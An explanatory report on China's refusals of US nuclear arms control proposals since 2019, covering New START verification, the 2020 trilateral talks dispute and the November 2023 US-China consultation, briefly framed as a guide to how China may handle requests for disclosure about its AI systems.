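# China's refusal of US proposals for nuclear arms control talks since 2019, and what it implies for AI disclosure

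## Nuclear arms control and the three largest arsenals

Nuclear arms control means agreements that limit, reduce or regulate nuclear weapons, and the talks that lead to them. The United States has negotiated such agreements with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, since the early 1970s. China has joined treaties open to many states, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but has never accepted a cap on its own arsenal. Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly asked China to join talks on nuclear weapons. China refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia in 2019 and 2020, held one consultation with the United States in November 2023, and suspended the follow-up in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it agreed with the United States and Russia to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but nobody is negotiating limits. The United States now also has an interest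 in knowing what China's artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how they perform in tests and when they go wrong. China's responses on nuclear weapons are one guide to how it may treat requests for such information.

### Four requests

A government that proposes arms control may want the other side to talk, reveal information, admit inspectors, or accept limits. Each is usually a bigger concession than the one before and depends on it. Inspectors need a declaration to check, and a limit that nobody can check gives a wary rival little assurance. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, included all four.

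The treaty set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. These talks demanded less of them than the rest of the treaty, because attending a meeting commits a state to very little beyond conceding that the subject is open for discussion. Diplomats also distinguish negotiations, which are meant to produce a binding text, from consultations, which are official exchanges of views without that aim.

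Governments use the term transparency for telling others about their forces, plans or systems. According to the US State Department's summary of New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons. Between these exchanges, they sent each other 43 types of notification, on matters such as missile movements, flight tests and new models. They also shared recordings of the data that missiles transmit in flight, for up to five tests a year. A state cannot take back such information if relations worsen.

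Verification means checking that a state's declarations are true, through inspection, data exchange or remote sensing. Under New START, the United States and Russia watched each other with their own satellites, and each could send inspectors up to 18 times a year. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), ten of those inspections could be at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a site with deployed missiles, the inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

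Counting the warheads on ten missiles a year, out of several hundred, would probably have exposed cheating on a scale that mattered militarily. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random each year. The chance of missing every violation in a year would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The inspectors would therefore have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year, and nearly a 90 per cent chance within two.

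New START's other provisions existed to support its limits on US and Russian nuclear forces. According to NTI (2021), a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, or 800 missiles and bombers including those not deployed. Both countries met these limits by 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. Verification broke down well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check.

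Declarations and inspections would have burdened China from the first day, years before the warhead limit did, which is a slightly unusual order. China's whole stockpile in January 2026 was about 620 warheads, so a ceiling of 1,550 would have let it grow to two and a half times that size.

### Counting the warheads

The figure of 620 is an outside estimate, since China publishes no total. It comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose researchers base their estimates on what they can observe of a country's missile forces and how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they believe it has produced. SIPRI's figures for the start of the period are in *World nuclear forces* (Kile and Kristensen, 2020), and the newest are in a later edition of the same yearbook chapter (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). For 2023, The Defense Post's *US, China Hold Rare Talks on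 Nuclear Arms Control* gives both SIPRI's and the Pentagon's numbers. The table counts warheads available for use, whether deployed or in storage, and excludes retired ones.

| Date | United States | Russia | China | US warheads per Chinese warhead | Source | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 3,800 | 4,315 | 320 | 11.9 | Kile and Kristensen | All figures approximate; no range given |
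| 2023 | 3,700 | 4,500 | 410 | 9.0 | SIPRI, in The Defense Post | Pentagon: more than 500 Chinese warheads, which puts the ratio below 7.4 |
| January 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 | Kristensen and Korda | All figures approximate; US Strategic Command puts Russia at about 4,600 |

The 2023 row best shows how far off estimates of China's stockpile can be. SIPRI and the Pentagon differed by at least 90 warheads, more than a fifth of SIPRI's figure, and China's growth in the few months between the two estimates can explain only part of that gap. It is still clear that the US stockpile barely changed in six years while China's nearly doubled, and the ratio of US to Chinese warheads fell by half.

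Much higher ratios also circulate because some counts include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which the United States and Russia each have more than a thousand. With these included, SIPRI's (2020) totals give 6,185 American warheads to 290 Chinese in January 2019, or 21 to one, and 18 to one a year later. The same method gives eight to one by January 2026. People can make China's arsenal look small by including retired warheads, or large by counting launchers instead. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

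### No first use and concealment

China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This no-first-use policy dates from Mao's time, and Beijing repeated it in a November 2025 white paper. The United States has made no such pledge. Its officials have said only that they would consider a nuclear strike in extreme circumstances, if vital American or allied interests were at stake.

A state that means to keep the pledge must be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back. In January 2020 the United States had about 1,750 warheads deployed, more than five for every warhead China owned. If American planners had known where each Chinese launcher and storage site was, they could in theory have aimed several warheads at every one. China's force was too small to survive such an attack by numbers, so it had to rely on concealment. Without knowing the locations, American planners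 would have had to assume that some missiles would survive, and a few are enough to destroy several cities.

For years, Chinese experts argued to Americans in unofficial meetings that opacity is key to deterrence when the arsenal is small, as Santoro (2022) reports in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, a volume by Chinese and American participants, recalls a dispute on the Chinese side over how much was enough. Some thought China needed to be able to land thousands of warheads on the United States. Others thought it enough to leave Washington unsure whether one might get through, which costs far less but works only while the uncertainty lasts. The second view explains why the Chinese experts seemed untroubled by America's thousands of warheads but worried a great deal about missile defences and precise conventional missiles. Conventional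 strikes might destroy most of a small force without the United States using nuclear weapons first, and the defences might then stop the rest.

Publishing the total number of weapons would not reveal where any of them are, but it would let an attacker work out how many it still had to find. That knowledge is useful against an arsenal of a few hundred weapons and less useful against a larger one, so the case for keeping the total secret weakens as China adds warheads.

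American participants also doubted the pledge itself, because China said little about how it would work in practice and a promise of this kind is easy to reinterpret in a war. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter in Roberts's volume, says the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Some of China's practice fits the pledge. Kristensen and Korda think China still stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from the missiles, which makes a sudden attack harder to launch. They also describe early-warning satellites and radars that would let China fire after it detects incoming missiles but before they land. Firing then would still be retaliation, but it would depend on the warning being correct.

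### Talks before 2019

China does discuss nuclear weapons with the United States in one recurring forum, the P5 process, which brings together the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Their officials first met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Hoell (2019) describes two aims: to convince states without nuclear weapons that the five take their treaty obligations seriously, and to agree on confidence-building measures that might make disarmament easier later. The meetings lapsed in 2017 and 2018, and China restarted them in 2019. China also led the work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms. BASIC (2013), a British think tank, approved of the glossary but found very little evidence that the closed-door meetings had achieved anything else.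 According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), officials meet infrequently and heads of state have never met in this forum. The process involves only the least demanding of the four requests.

Santoro judged in 2022 that the United States and China had never held a dedicated official dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. They had broader meetings in which nuclear weapons were one topic among many. According to China's State Council, the two governments held the seventh round of a consultation on strategic security and multilateral arms control in February 2015. Their diplomats and military officers also met in a Strategic Security Dialogue. The US State Department's *Deputy Secretary Blinken's Trip to China* (2016) lists North Korea's recent nuclear test and maritime disputes among the topics of an interim round in January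 2016.

Roberts counts three high-level agreements to start an official US-China nuclear dialogue, in 1991, 1996 and 2006, and calls all of them false starts. The 2006 agreement led to one meeting, an experts' seminar on nuclear issues that the two defence ministries held at the Pentagon in April 2008. They agreed to hold another, but later that year Washington decided on an arms sale to Taiwan, military exchanges stopped, and the second seminar never took place.

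The Obama administration tried again, inviting China to discuss strategic stability, a condition in which no side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. In a Nanjing speech, *Strategic Stability in East Asia*, Rose (2014) offered to discuss missile defence, space and conventional precision weapons along with nuclear weapons, and asked China to be more open about its nuclear plans. Roberts writes that China's experts apparently advised their leaders unanimously to accept. The Party leadership declined. Some Chinese participants blamed the Americans for never defining strategic stability precisely, and the term did cause trouble. Santoro found that US experts used it narrowly, about crises and arms races, while Chinese experts used it to cover all of foreign policy.

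Unofficial meetings partly made up for the lack of official talks. Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese experts, military officers and officials met 22 times in Beijing and Hawaii, all in a private capacity, with about $5 million in funding from the US Defense Department. They disagreed about how to build trust. The Americans held that small practical steps at working level create confidence, which then spreads up to the leaders. The Chinese held that trust has to start with the leaders, and that cooperation at lower levels can backfire without it. They cited the exchange programme between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended in American allegations of Chinese espionage. The American approach would be to start with the least demanding request and work up, but on the Chinese view even that request may have to wait until political relations are good.

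In 2018 the Chinese side postponed that year's Beijing meeting of the unofficial talks, citing new US sanctions on a department of its armed forces. Fewer senior officers came to the meetings that did take place, and some Chinese participants had trouble with visas or were harassed at US airports. In 2019 the Defense Department agency that funded the series withdrew its support, partly because it did not want unofficial talks to become a permanent substitute for official ones. The last official bilateral meeting on arms control before 2023 was held in Beijing in 2018, according to Kuramitsu (2023) in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Some contact continued. In July 2019 Fu Cong, who headed the arms control department of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, met US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford. The two-sentence notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) names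 non-proliferation as the only specific topic and specifies that Fu met Ford "at request".

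## The US call for trilateral talks, 2019–2020

In April 2019 New START had less than two years to run. The American and Russian presidents could extend it by up to five years simply by agreeing to, but President Donald Trump wanted a broader deal. On 4 April, at the White House with the Chinese vice-premier Liu He, Trump called it ridiculous that the United States, Russia and China were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on weapons, and suggested that the three stop together. He then ordered his staff to seek a new agreement. On 25 April a senior White House official told reporters that it should include Russia and China and cover "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles", according to Reif and Taheran's *U.S. Seeks Broader Nuclear Arms Pact* (2019).

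No treaty had ever limited every warhead, including the stored and short-range ones that New START left out. Checking such a limit would have meant letting foreign inspectors into storage sites, which the United States and Russia had not agreed to in almost fifty years of negotiating with each other. The United States was asking China, which had never accepted a cap of any kind, to accept this one as its first.

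American arms control specialists supported the aim but doubted that the administration had worked out how to achieve it. *Trump's Arms Control Gambit* (2019), first published by the Arms Control Association and later by Global Issues, concluded that the administration had "no plan, strategy, or capacity" to negotiate such a deal. Alexandra Bell of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) wanted New START extended first, because talks among several countries would take much longer.

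On 3 May 2019 Trump said he had already spoken with the Chinese and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal" (Arms Control Association, *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*). Three days later Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang said that China would not take part in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on May 6, 2019*, 2019). He gave two reasons, which Chinese officials repeated for the next year and a half. The first was that China kept its nuclear force at the minimum its security required, an order of magnitude smaller than the US and Russian forces. The second was that the countries with the largest arsenals had "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament, so they should first make drastic, verifiable and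 irreversible cuts, which would "create conditions" for others to join. Kulacki (2019), in *China's Counterproductive Response on New START*, thought Beijing had made a mistake by refusing outright.

Trump kept saying that China was willing to negotiate. On 4 November he said the United States was in talks with Russia and China, and the next day Geng answered that the precondition for a three-way treaty did not exist, according to CGTN's *China says it's not joining a trilateral arms control treaty* (2019). In December Trump said Beijing was "extremely excited about getting involved". Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, was the first official to admit otherwise in public, saying on 11 February 2020 that the Chinese "are not interested in arms control", as Reif and Bugos (2020) note in *U.S.-Russia Talks to Begin Soon, U.S. Says*. By then Trump had been claiming for nine months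 that China was interested, while Chinese officials kept denying it, which can't have helped persuade Beijing that the offer was carefully considered.

### The invitation to two-way talks

The State Department had meanwhile made a more modest proposal. On 19 December 2019 Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, formally invited China to a "strategic security dialogue on nuclear risk reduction & arms control", according to the news agency Trend. The proposal was only for talks, and only with the United States. It was still linked to the larger plan, since Ford had said in Brussels six days earlier that the United States was committed to negotiating a trilateral agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Warns Time Running Out for New START*.

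Ford and Fu Cong, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, disagree about whether China ever answered. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Powers Discuss Arms Control* (2020) records that the P5 met in London in February 2020 with 16 non-nuclear-weapon states to discuss subjects including transparency and verification. Fu said there that Beijing would reply to Ford "soon". On 12 November both men spoke by video at a European Union conference. In *Arms Control and International Security Since January 2017*, Ford (2020) said that no answer had come in nearly a year and accused the Chinese Communist Party of contempt for risk-reduction diplomacy.

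Fu told Ford that his information was out of date. In *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (Fu, 2020), Fu said he had exchanged several rounds of letters with Marshall Billingslea, whom Trump had made special envoy for arms control that spring, and that they had also had a not very pleasant phone call. According to Fu, China had said it was ready to talk, but Billingslea insisted on meeting in person, Fu proposed a video meeting because of the pandemic, and they got no further.

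Both accounts can be true. Fu acknowledged that Ford had written to him in 2019 but said only that he had answered Billingslea, so Ford may never have received the reply he was promised. A US statement of 9 July, reported by AFP on Channels Television, supports one detail of Fu's account. In it, State Department spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus said the next steps "will need to include face-to-face meetings". American and Russian officials met in Vienna three times that summer, so the pandemic had not made travel impossible. Either government could have had the dialogue it wanted by giving way on the format, but neither did.

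### Vienna, June 2020

On 8 June, Billingslea invited China to join his first meeting with the Russians, set for 22 June in Vienna. Hua Chunying, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, declined the next day. Billingslea asked Beijing to reconsider, tweeting that great-power status "requires behaving with Great Power responsibility", as Reif and Bugos (2020) recount in *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. Hua refused again on 11 June, but less absolutely, saying it was "not yet the right timing" for China to join nuclear disarmament talks, according to Xinhua's *China won't join so-called China-US-Russia arms control talks* (2020).

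Shortly before the meeting began, Billingslea tweeted a photograph of the negotiating table with small Chinese flags in front of empty seats. "China is a no-show," he wrote, and accused Beijing of hiding a "crash nuclear build-up" behind a "Great Wall of Secrecy". Fu replied on Twitter that it was odd to display Chinese flags without China's consent, and wished the Americans luck with extending New START. China's mission in Vienna reposted the picture with the caption "US performance art?", according to Reuters' *China rebukes US envoy for photo stunt at nuclear talks with Russia*. The next day the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian pointed out that the flags were wrong. He did not say how, but Global Times' *FM slams US envoy's tweet, urges US to stop playing 'boring tricks'* (2020) reported that the stars were in the wrong place.

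The Russians at the talks posted photographs with no Chinese flags in them. Their ambassador to Austria said that Billingslea had staged his picture and that no Chinese flags were in the room during the meeting, according to RFE/RL's *The Art Of The Trilateral Deal?*. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control analyst, told RFE/RL that the episode made him wonder whether the Americans wanted an agreement or an image. China had already refused twice that month, so the photograph was much more likely meant to embarrass Beijing in front of other governments than to bring its diplomats to Vienna. That fits Billingslea's complaint three days later that the Chinese had "stood up the world".

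He also said publicly that before the United States would extend New START, it wanted progress towards a trilateral agreement that included China, covered all nuclear warheads and had strong verification. This meant that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could help to end it by refusing to join talks.

### What Washington put on paper

Across their statements, US officials asked China for everything that New START required of Russia and more, but in practice they only ever invited China to attend a meeting. They did not say how many warheads China could keep, which weapons would count, what inspectors would see or what China would get in return.

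As far as the public record shows, Washington never sent China a written proposal for an agreement. White House officials had no proposal to show reporters when they briefed them in February 2020. That summer, Reif and Bugos found that the administration had still not made a concrete one or named any concession it might offer. The Russians, who took part in talks with the US, had the same complaint. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on 10 July that the Americans had not "put on paper anything of what they said" about moving to a multilateral format, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. Ford and Fu both describe letters to Beijing, but the known contents concern whether and how to meet.

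Ford's invitation of December 2019 was still reasonable, since governments often hold talks to find out what a proposal should contain. But Washington had announced the outcome it wanted, limits on every Chinese warhead, before any talks began. It had also given China little reason to expect concessions in return. Fu said in October that China would insist on discussing missile defence in any bilateral dialogue. In July, at his confirmation hearing for a State Department post, Billingslea had confirmed to a senator that the United States would not restrict its missile defence options in negotiations with Russia, and he is unlikely to have had a better offer in mind for China.

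### Coming down to the Chinese level

On 8 July 2020 Fu told a press briefing in Beijing that China would gladly join the talks within a day if the United States agreed to "come down to the Chinese level". He immediately added that "we know that's not going to happen", CNN (2020) reported. To reach that level, the United States would have had to give up more than nine in ten of its usable warheads, based on SIPRI's figures for that year.

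The State Department replied the next day that it welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations", though Fu had made no such commitment. Ortagus recommended that China meet the United States and Russia separately as well as join three-way talks. Zhao Lijian said the US statement reminded him of a Chinese phrase about a bright person who plays dumb. He said the Americans had distorted China's position, which showed that the trilateral talks were "political tricks rather than sincere, serious proposals" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020*, 2020).

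Fu's condition amounted to a refusal. In October he told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he did not expect the United States to meet it, "maybe not in my lifetime". The condition also depended on a number that China was determined to keep secret. Asked in the same interview about American estimates of China's stockpile, Fu would not confirm any figure, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Unless China disclosed the size of its stockpile, US officials could not have known for certain what China's level was or shown that the United States had reached it.

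Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said in June that China had "no incentive whatsoever to participate", and that a treaty setting equal limits for everyone would have to authorise China to build far more weapons than it was thought to have. Trump came close to agreeing on 30 July, when he told reporters that China was "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and that "we'll talk about that later". He said the US would settle with Russia first, and then the two would "go to China together".

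### "China will never participate"

On 12 October 2020 Geng Shuang, by then China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" to expect China to join a trilateral negotiation. "China will never participate in such a negotiation," he said, "and will never accept any coercion or blackmail." Xinhua's *Envoy* (2020) printed the speech in full.

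This sounds much firmer than Hua's "not yet" in June, or the same phrase from China's ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, in August. But Geng also urged the United States to reduce its arsenal to "create conditions" for other nuclear-armed states to join multilateral disarmament, and three days later Fu again told Kommersant that China would gladly join if the Americans made cuts. Geng had permanently ruled out only the three-way negotiation that Washington had proposed, with the arsenals as they stood, so China's position on limits had not really changed since May 2019.

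Fu gave the fullest account of China's reasons to Kommersant. He said China refused because of the "huge disparity" between the arsenals. He objected to the American phrase "three largest nuclear weapon states", saying there were only two, and thought it more reasonable to class China with France and Britain. He said he did not know whether China had more warheads than they did, because China needed some ambiguity about its numbers. When the reporter argued that arms control was a great-power club that it was a privilege to join, Fu answered that China did not aspire to be a superpower, "least of all, in the nuclear field".

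The idea that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first predates this dispute. Fu traced it to the final document of the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, held in 1978, and to the outcomes of later Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences. The principle does not specify how far the United States and Russia must cut before the others have to follow. When the chair of the European Union conference asked Fu whether China would negotiate if both countries committed to reductions, he called it "a big 'if'" and said that China did not believe it would happen.

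Chinese officials also questioned American motives. China Daily (2020) quoted Fu as calling the invitation a "ploy" to "create a pretext" for walking away from New START, and saying the real purpose was to have a "free hand in seeking military superiority". He could point to three other agreements that the administration had left or planned to leave. In 2018 it left the agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and soon began discussing putting such missiles in Asia. In May 2020 it announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Ford blamed Russian violations for the last two decisions. Fu said the withdrawals had damaged American credibility but were not why China had refused.

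With each refusal, China listed forums where it would talk. It offered to discuss strategic stability and risk reduction among the P5, and it wanted those meetings to cover missile defence and outer space as well. It also named the UN and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. In August, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Fu proposed that the five promise not to target one another and conclude a treaty on no first use. Some of these were real offers of dialogue, and Fu complained with some justification that American officials belittled the P5. But nobody in these forums was negotiating a limit on China's arsenal, and China was unlikely to be asked for one there.

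### The American case

Billingslea argued that China was arming quickly and in secret, and that a treaty between two countries could no longer contain the danger. In a speech in October 2020 he said that China had been "totally unconstrained for the past three decades" and had built between 1,000 and 2,000 medium-range ballistic and cruise missiles of 13 types, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020). He also criticised China's activity at its Lop Nur test site, where US officials later alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test in June 2020. Elsewhere he said that China apparently intended to reach some form of nuclear parity with the United States and Russia.

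Billingslea also said China was "perilously close" to violating Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its members, including China, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article does not require three-way talks, so refusing them is weak evidence of a violation unless China was also refusing to negotiate limits everywhere else. China was largely doing so, which gave the charge more force than Chinese officials acknowledged.

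American officials gave conflicting estimates of China's arsenal. In its 2020 annual report, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. Kommersant's reporter told Fu that American officials, including Billingslea, were saying China might already have 1,000 warheads. Fu said he hoped Billingslea had read the Pentagon's report. In November he said that, by definition, China would not expand its arsenal "to a large extent". The Pentagon's estimate passed 500 in 2023. The Americans were right that a rapid expansion was coming, and the Pentagon's forecast proved too low, but in 2020 they were relying on Billingslea to persuade others, and the Pentagon did not support his figures.

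### New START as leverage

The administration's supporters saw an unconditional extension of New START as a concession. James Anderson, then the acting head of policy at the Pentagon, wrote in July that renewing the treaty without conditions for bringing China into arms control carried risks for future security. There was some logic in this, since Chinese officials called for the extension in nearly every statement refusing talks, and China benefited from a treaty that limited the American arsenal but not its own. Threatening to let the treaty lapse was one of the few ways Washington could pressure Beijing.

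The threat was weak because carrying it out would have mostly hurt the United States, which relied on New START to keep track of Russia's weapons. "Without the treaty and its verification provisions, we'd be flying blind," Admiral Michael Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House committee in December 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Puts Ball in Trump's Court on New START Extension*. The threat also had a fixed date, February 2021, so China could wait it out. Tong Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, saw no chance that Beijing would change its long-held views before then, although he thought its growing power would eventually push it towards arms control.

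Some critics agreed with Fu that the demand was a pretext. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association told RFE/RL that the approach looked more like "running out the clock on New START than trying to extend it". Others thought there was too little time. The evidence for a pretext is circumstantial. The administration had not produced a proposal, had set a condition that China was certain to reject, and had already abandoned other treaties. But from August onwards it set China aside and bargained with Russia over an extension, which is evidence against a pretext. American allies were in an awkward position. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, agreed that China should be involved, but said that without an agreement that included China, the right thing was to extend New START.

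### Russia's position and the extension

The United States hoped that Russia would persuade China to join the talks. In January 2020 the US representative at the Conference on Disarmament, Robert Wood, claimed that Washington and Moscow had an "understanding" about pursuing trilateral talks. Three weeks later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia "will not try to convince China". He later called pressing Beijing on the matter "undiplomatic", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

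Russia wanted France and Britain, America's nuclear-armed allies, to join the talks if China did. Moscow had wanted other nuclear powers included since 2011, when it was responding to President Obama's proposal for further bilateral cuts, according to Brookings' *Russia's shifting views of multilateral nuclear arms control with China*. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov explained in June 2020 that each further cut raises "the price for every single warhead", as reported in DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks*. As Russia's arsenal shrinks, the few hundred French and British warheads make up a larger share of what it faces.

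Billingslea answered that China's build-up was a much greater threat than the French and British arsenals. He may have been right, but the United States was asking Russia to include China, which worried Washington, while leaving out France and Britain, whose arsenals worried Moscow. When Kommersant asked Fu whether French and British participation would make China more willing to join talks, he called the question hypothetical and talked instead about the merits of the P5.

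In August the United States changed its conditions for extending New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shifts Arms Control Strategy with Russia*, Billingslea made an extension depend on Russia agreeing to a new framework and to fixes for what he called the treaty's verification deficiencies. In October Russia proposed a one-year extension. The United States would accept only if both countries also froze their total numbers of warheads, and they had not settled the terms when Trump lost the election in November.

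Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. He and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it for the full five years, to February 2026, with no obligations for China. When they met that June, they pledged to build on the extension with a "strategic stability" dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Good Start, But Serious Challenges Lay Ahead* (2021).

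## The Washington consultation of November 2023 and each side's proposals

President Joe Biden's administration wanted direct talks with China instead of three-way talks that included Russia. In a video call in November 2021, Biden raised strategic stability with China's president, Xi Jinping. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards that the two had agreed to look at starting discussions on it. No arms control meeting followed for almost two years.

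In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, delivered on 2 June 2023, Sullivan (2023) said the United States was willing to hold bilateral arms control discussions with Russia and with China "without preconditions". He proposed no cap on Chinese warheads, and hoped only that Beijing would accept "substantive engagement on strategic nuclear issues" as one topic among several. This was a much smaller request than Trump's in 2019, which had started from a limit on every warhead. However, Sullivan added that the limits the United States could agree with Russia after New START would depend partly on the size of China's build-up.

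Sullivan also complained that China had declined to share the size and scope of its nuclear forces or to give notice of missile launches. Above all, it had not been willing to "compartmentalize" strategic stability, by which he meant discussing nuclear danger regardless of the two governments' other disputes. He said this practice had been the bedrock of nuclear security for decades. But Russia was abandoning it too. In December 2023 it rejected a US proposal for talks on what should follow New START, citing American support for Ukraine, according to a US official interviewed in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024).

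Five months after the speech, while the two governments were preparing a summit, China agreed to meet. Relations had been bad at the start of the year. Xi refused a call from Biden after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February, according to Gupta's *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (2024). Sullivan then met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Vienna in May and in Malta in September, and several members of Biden's cabinet went to Beijing. On 27 October Wang and Sullivan met in Washington and agreed to work towards a meeting of the two presidents, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023). Three days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced "consultations on arms control and non-proliferation", along with talks on maritime affairs and other issues, according to Reuters' *China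 agrees nuclear arms control talks*.

The Arms Control Association (2023) presented the consultation as a result of Sullivan's offer, but the timing suggests that the summit mattered more. The nuclear meeting was one of several held within about two weeks, with others covering economic policy, finance, North Korea and maritime issues. That fits what Chinese experts had told Americans in the unofficial talks, that trust has to start with the leaders. It also meant that China had not separated nuclear talks from the rest of the relationship. It had agreed to meet because relations were improving, and could withdraw from the next meeting if they got worse.

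### The meeting of 6 November

Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo at the State Department on 6 November 2023. Sun held the Chinese Foreign Ministry post that Fu Cong had held in 2020. Neither government was there to negotiate. Rajagopalan's *China-US Nuclear Arms Control Talks* notes that the White House had told Reuters a few days earlier that the meeting "would not resemble formal arms reduction talks".

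US officials called the November 2023 consultation the first such meeting since the Obama administration, which ended in January 2017, although there were official talks in Beijing in 2018 and Fu met Christopher Ford in July 2019. The two governments had still gone several years without a proper conversation about nuclear arms control.

The meeting produced no agreement and no date for another. A senior US official told Reuters the next day that holding the meeting was constructive in itself, but he would not call it substantive because that "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred" (*US says China reveals little in arms control talks*). The Americans had asked about China's nuclear doctrine, policies and budgets, but the official said they learned nothing new.

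Stewart gave a slightly more positive account in an April 2024 interview with Kimball and Giacomo. She said the Chinese had made no proposals but had asked questions, which she had encouraged. Many of the American questions "couldn't be answered by China". She had brought officials from several agencies, and thought the Chinese had done so only "to a certain degree". She wanted both sides to send their best experts to the next meeting. Sun was a diplomat, and may have lacked both the knowledge and the authority to answer, because China's armed forces run the nuclear arsenal under the Party's Central Military Commission.

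### Two accounts of one meeting

The Chinese Foreign Ministry and the US State Department each published a statement. The Chinese statement is *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). Kuramitsu and Reuters quote the main points of the US statement.

| Subject | US State Department | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and in-depth" | "In-depth, candid and constructive" |
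| Purpose of talking | Keep lines of communication open and manage the relationship responsibly | Increase mutual trust, "pool more consensus", manage differences and explore cooperation |
| China's nuclear forces | Calls for "increased PRC nuclear transparency" | No mention |
| Reducing risks | Calls for practical measures in several domains, "including nuclear and outer space" | No mention |
| Outer space | A domain in which to reduce risks | "Outer space security", one item in a list |
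| Arms race | Calls for steps to "help avert an unconstrained arms race" | No mention |
| Treaties and other weapons | "Arms control and nonproliferation", in general terms | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the P5, nuclear security, export control, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and "regular arms control" |
| Terms of the relationship | Competition that does not "veer into conflict" | "Mutual respect", including for each other's sovereignty, security and development interests |

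The Chinese ministry's list is long, but almost none of it concerns China's arsenal. It includes two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, export rules, and nuclear security, which usually means protecting nuclear material from theft. "Regular arms control" is probably a clumsy translation of the Chinese for conventional arms control. Nothing in the statement indicates that the United States had asked China about its nuclear weapons. Outer space is the only specific subject that clearly appears in both statements. The Americans treated it as a source of danger to be reduced, while the Chinese only named it.

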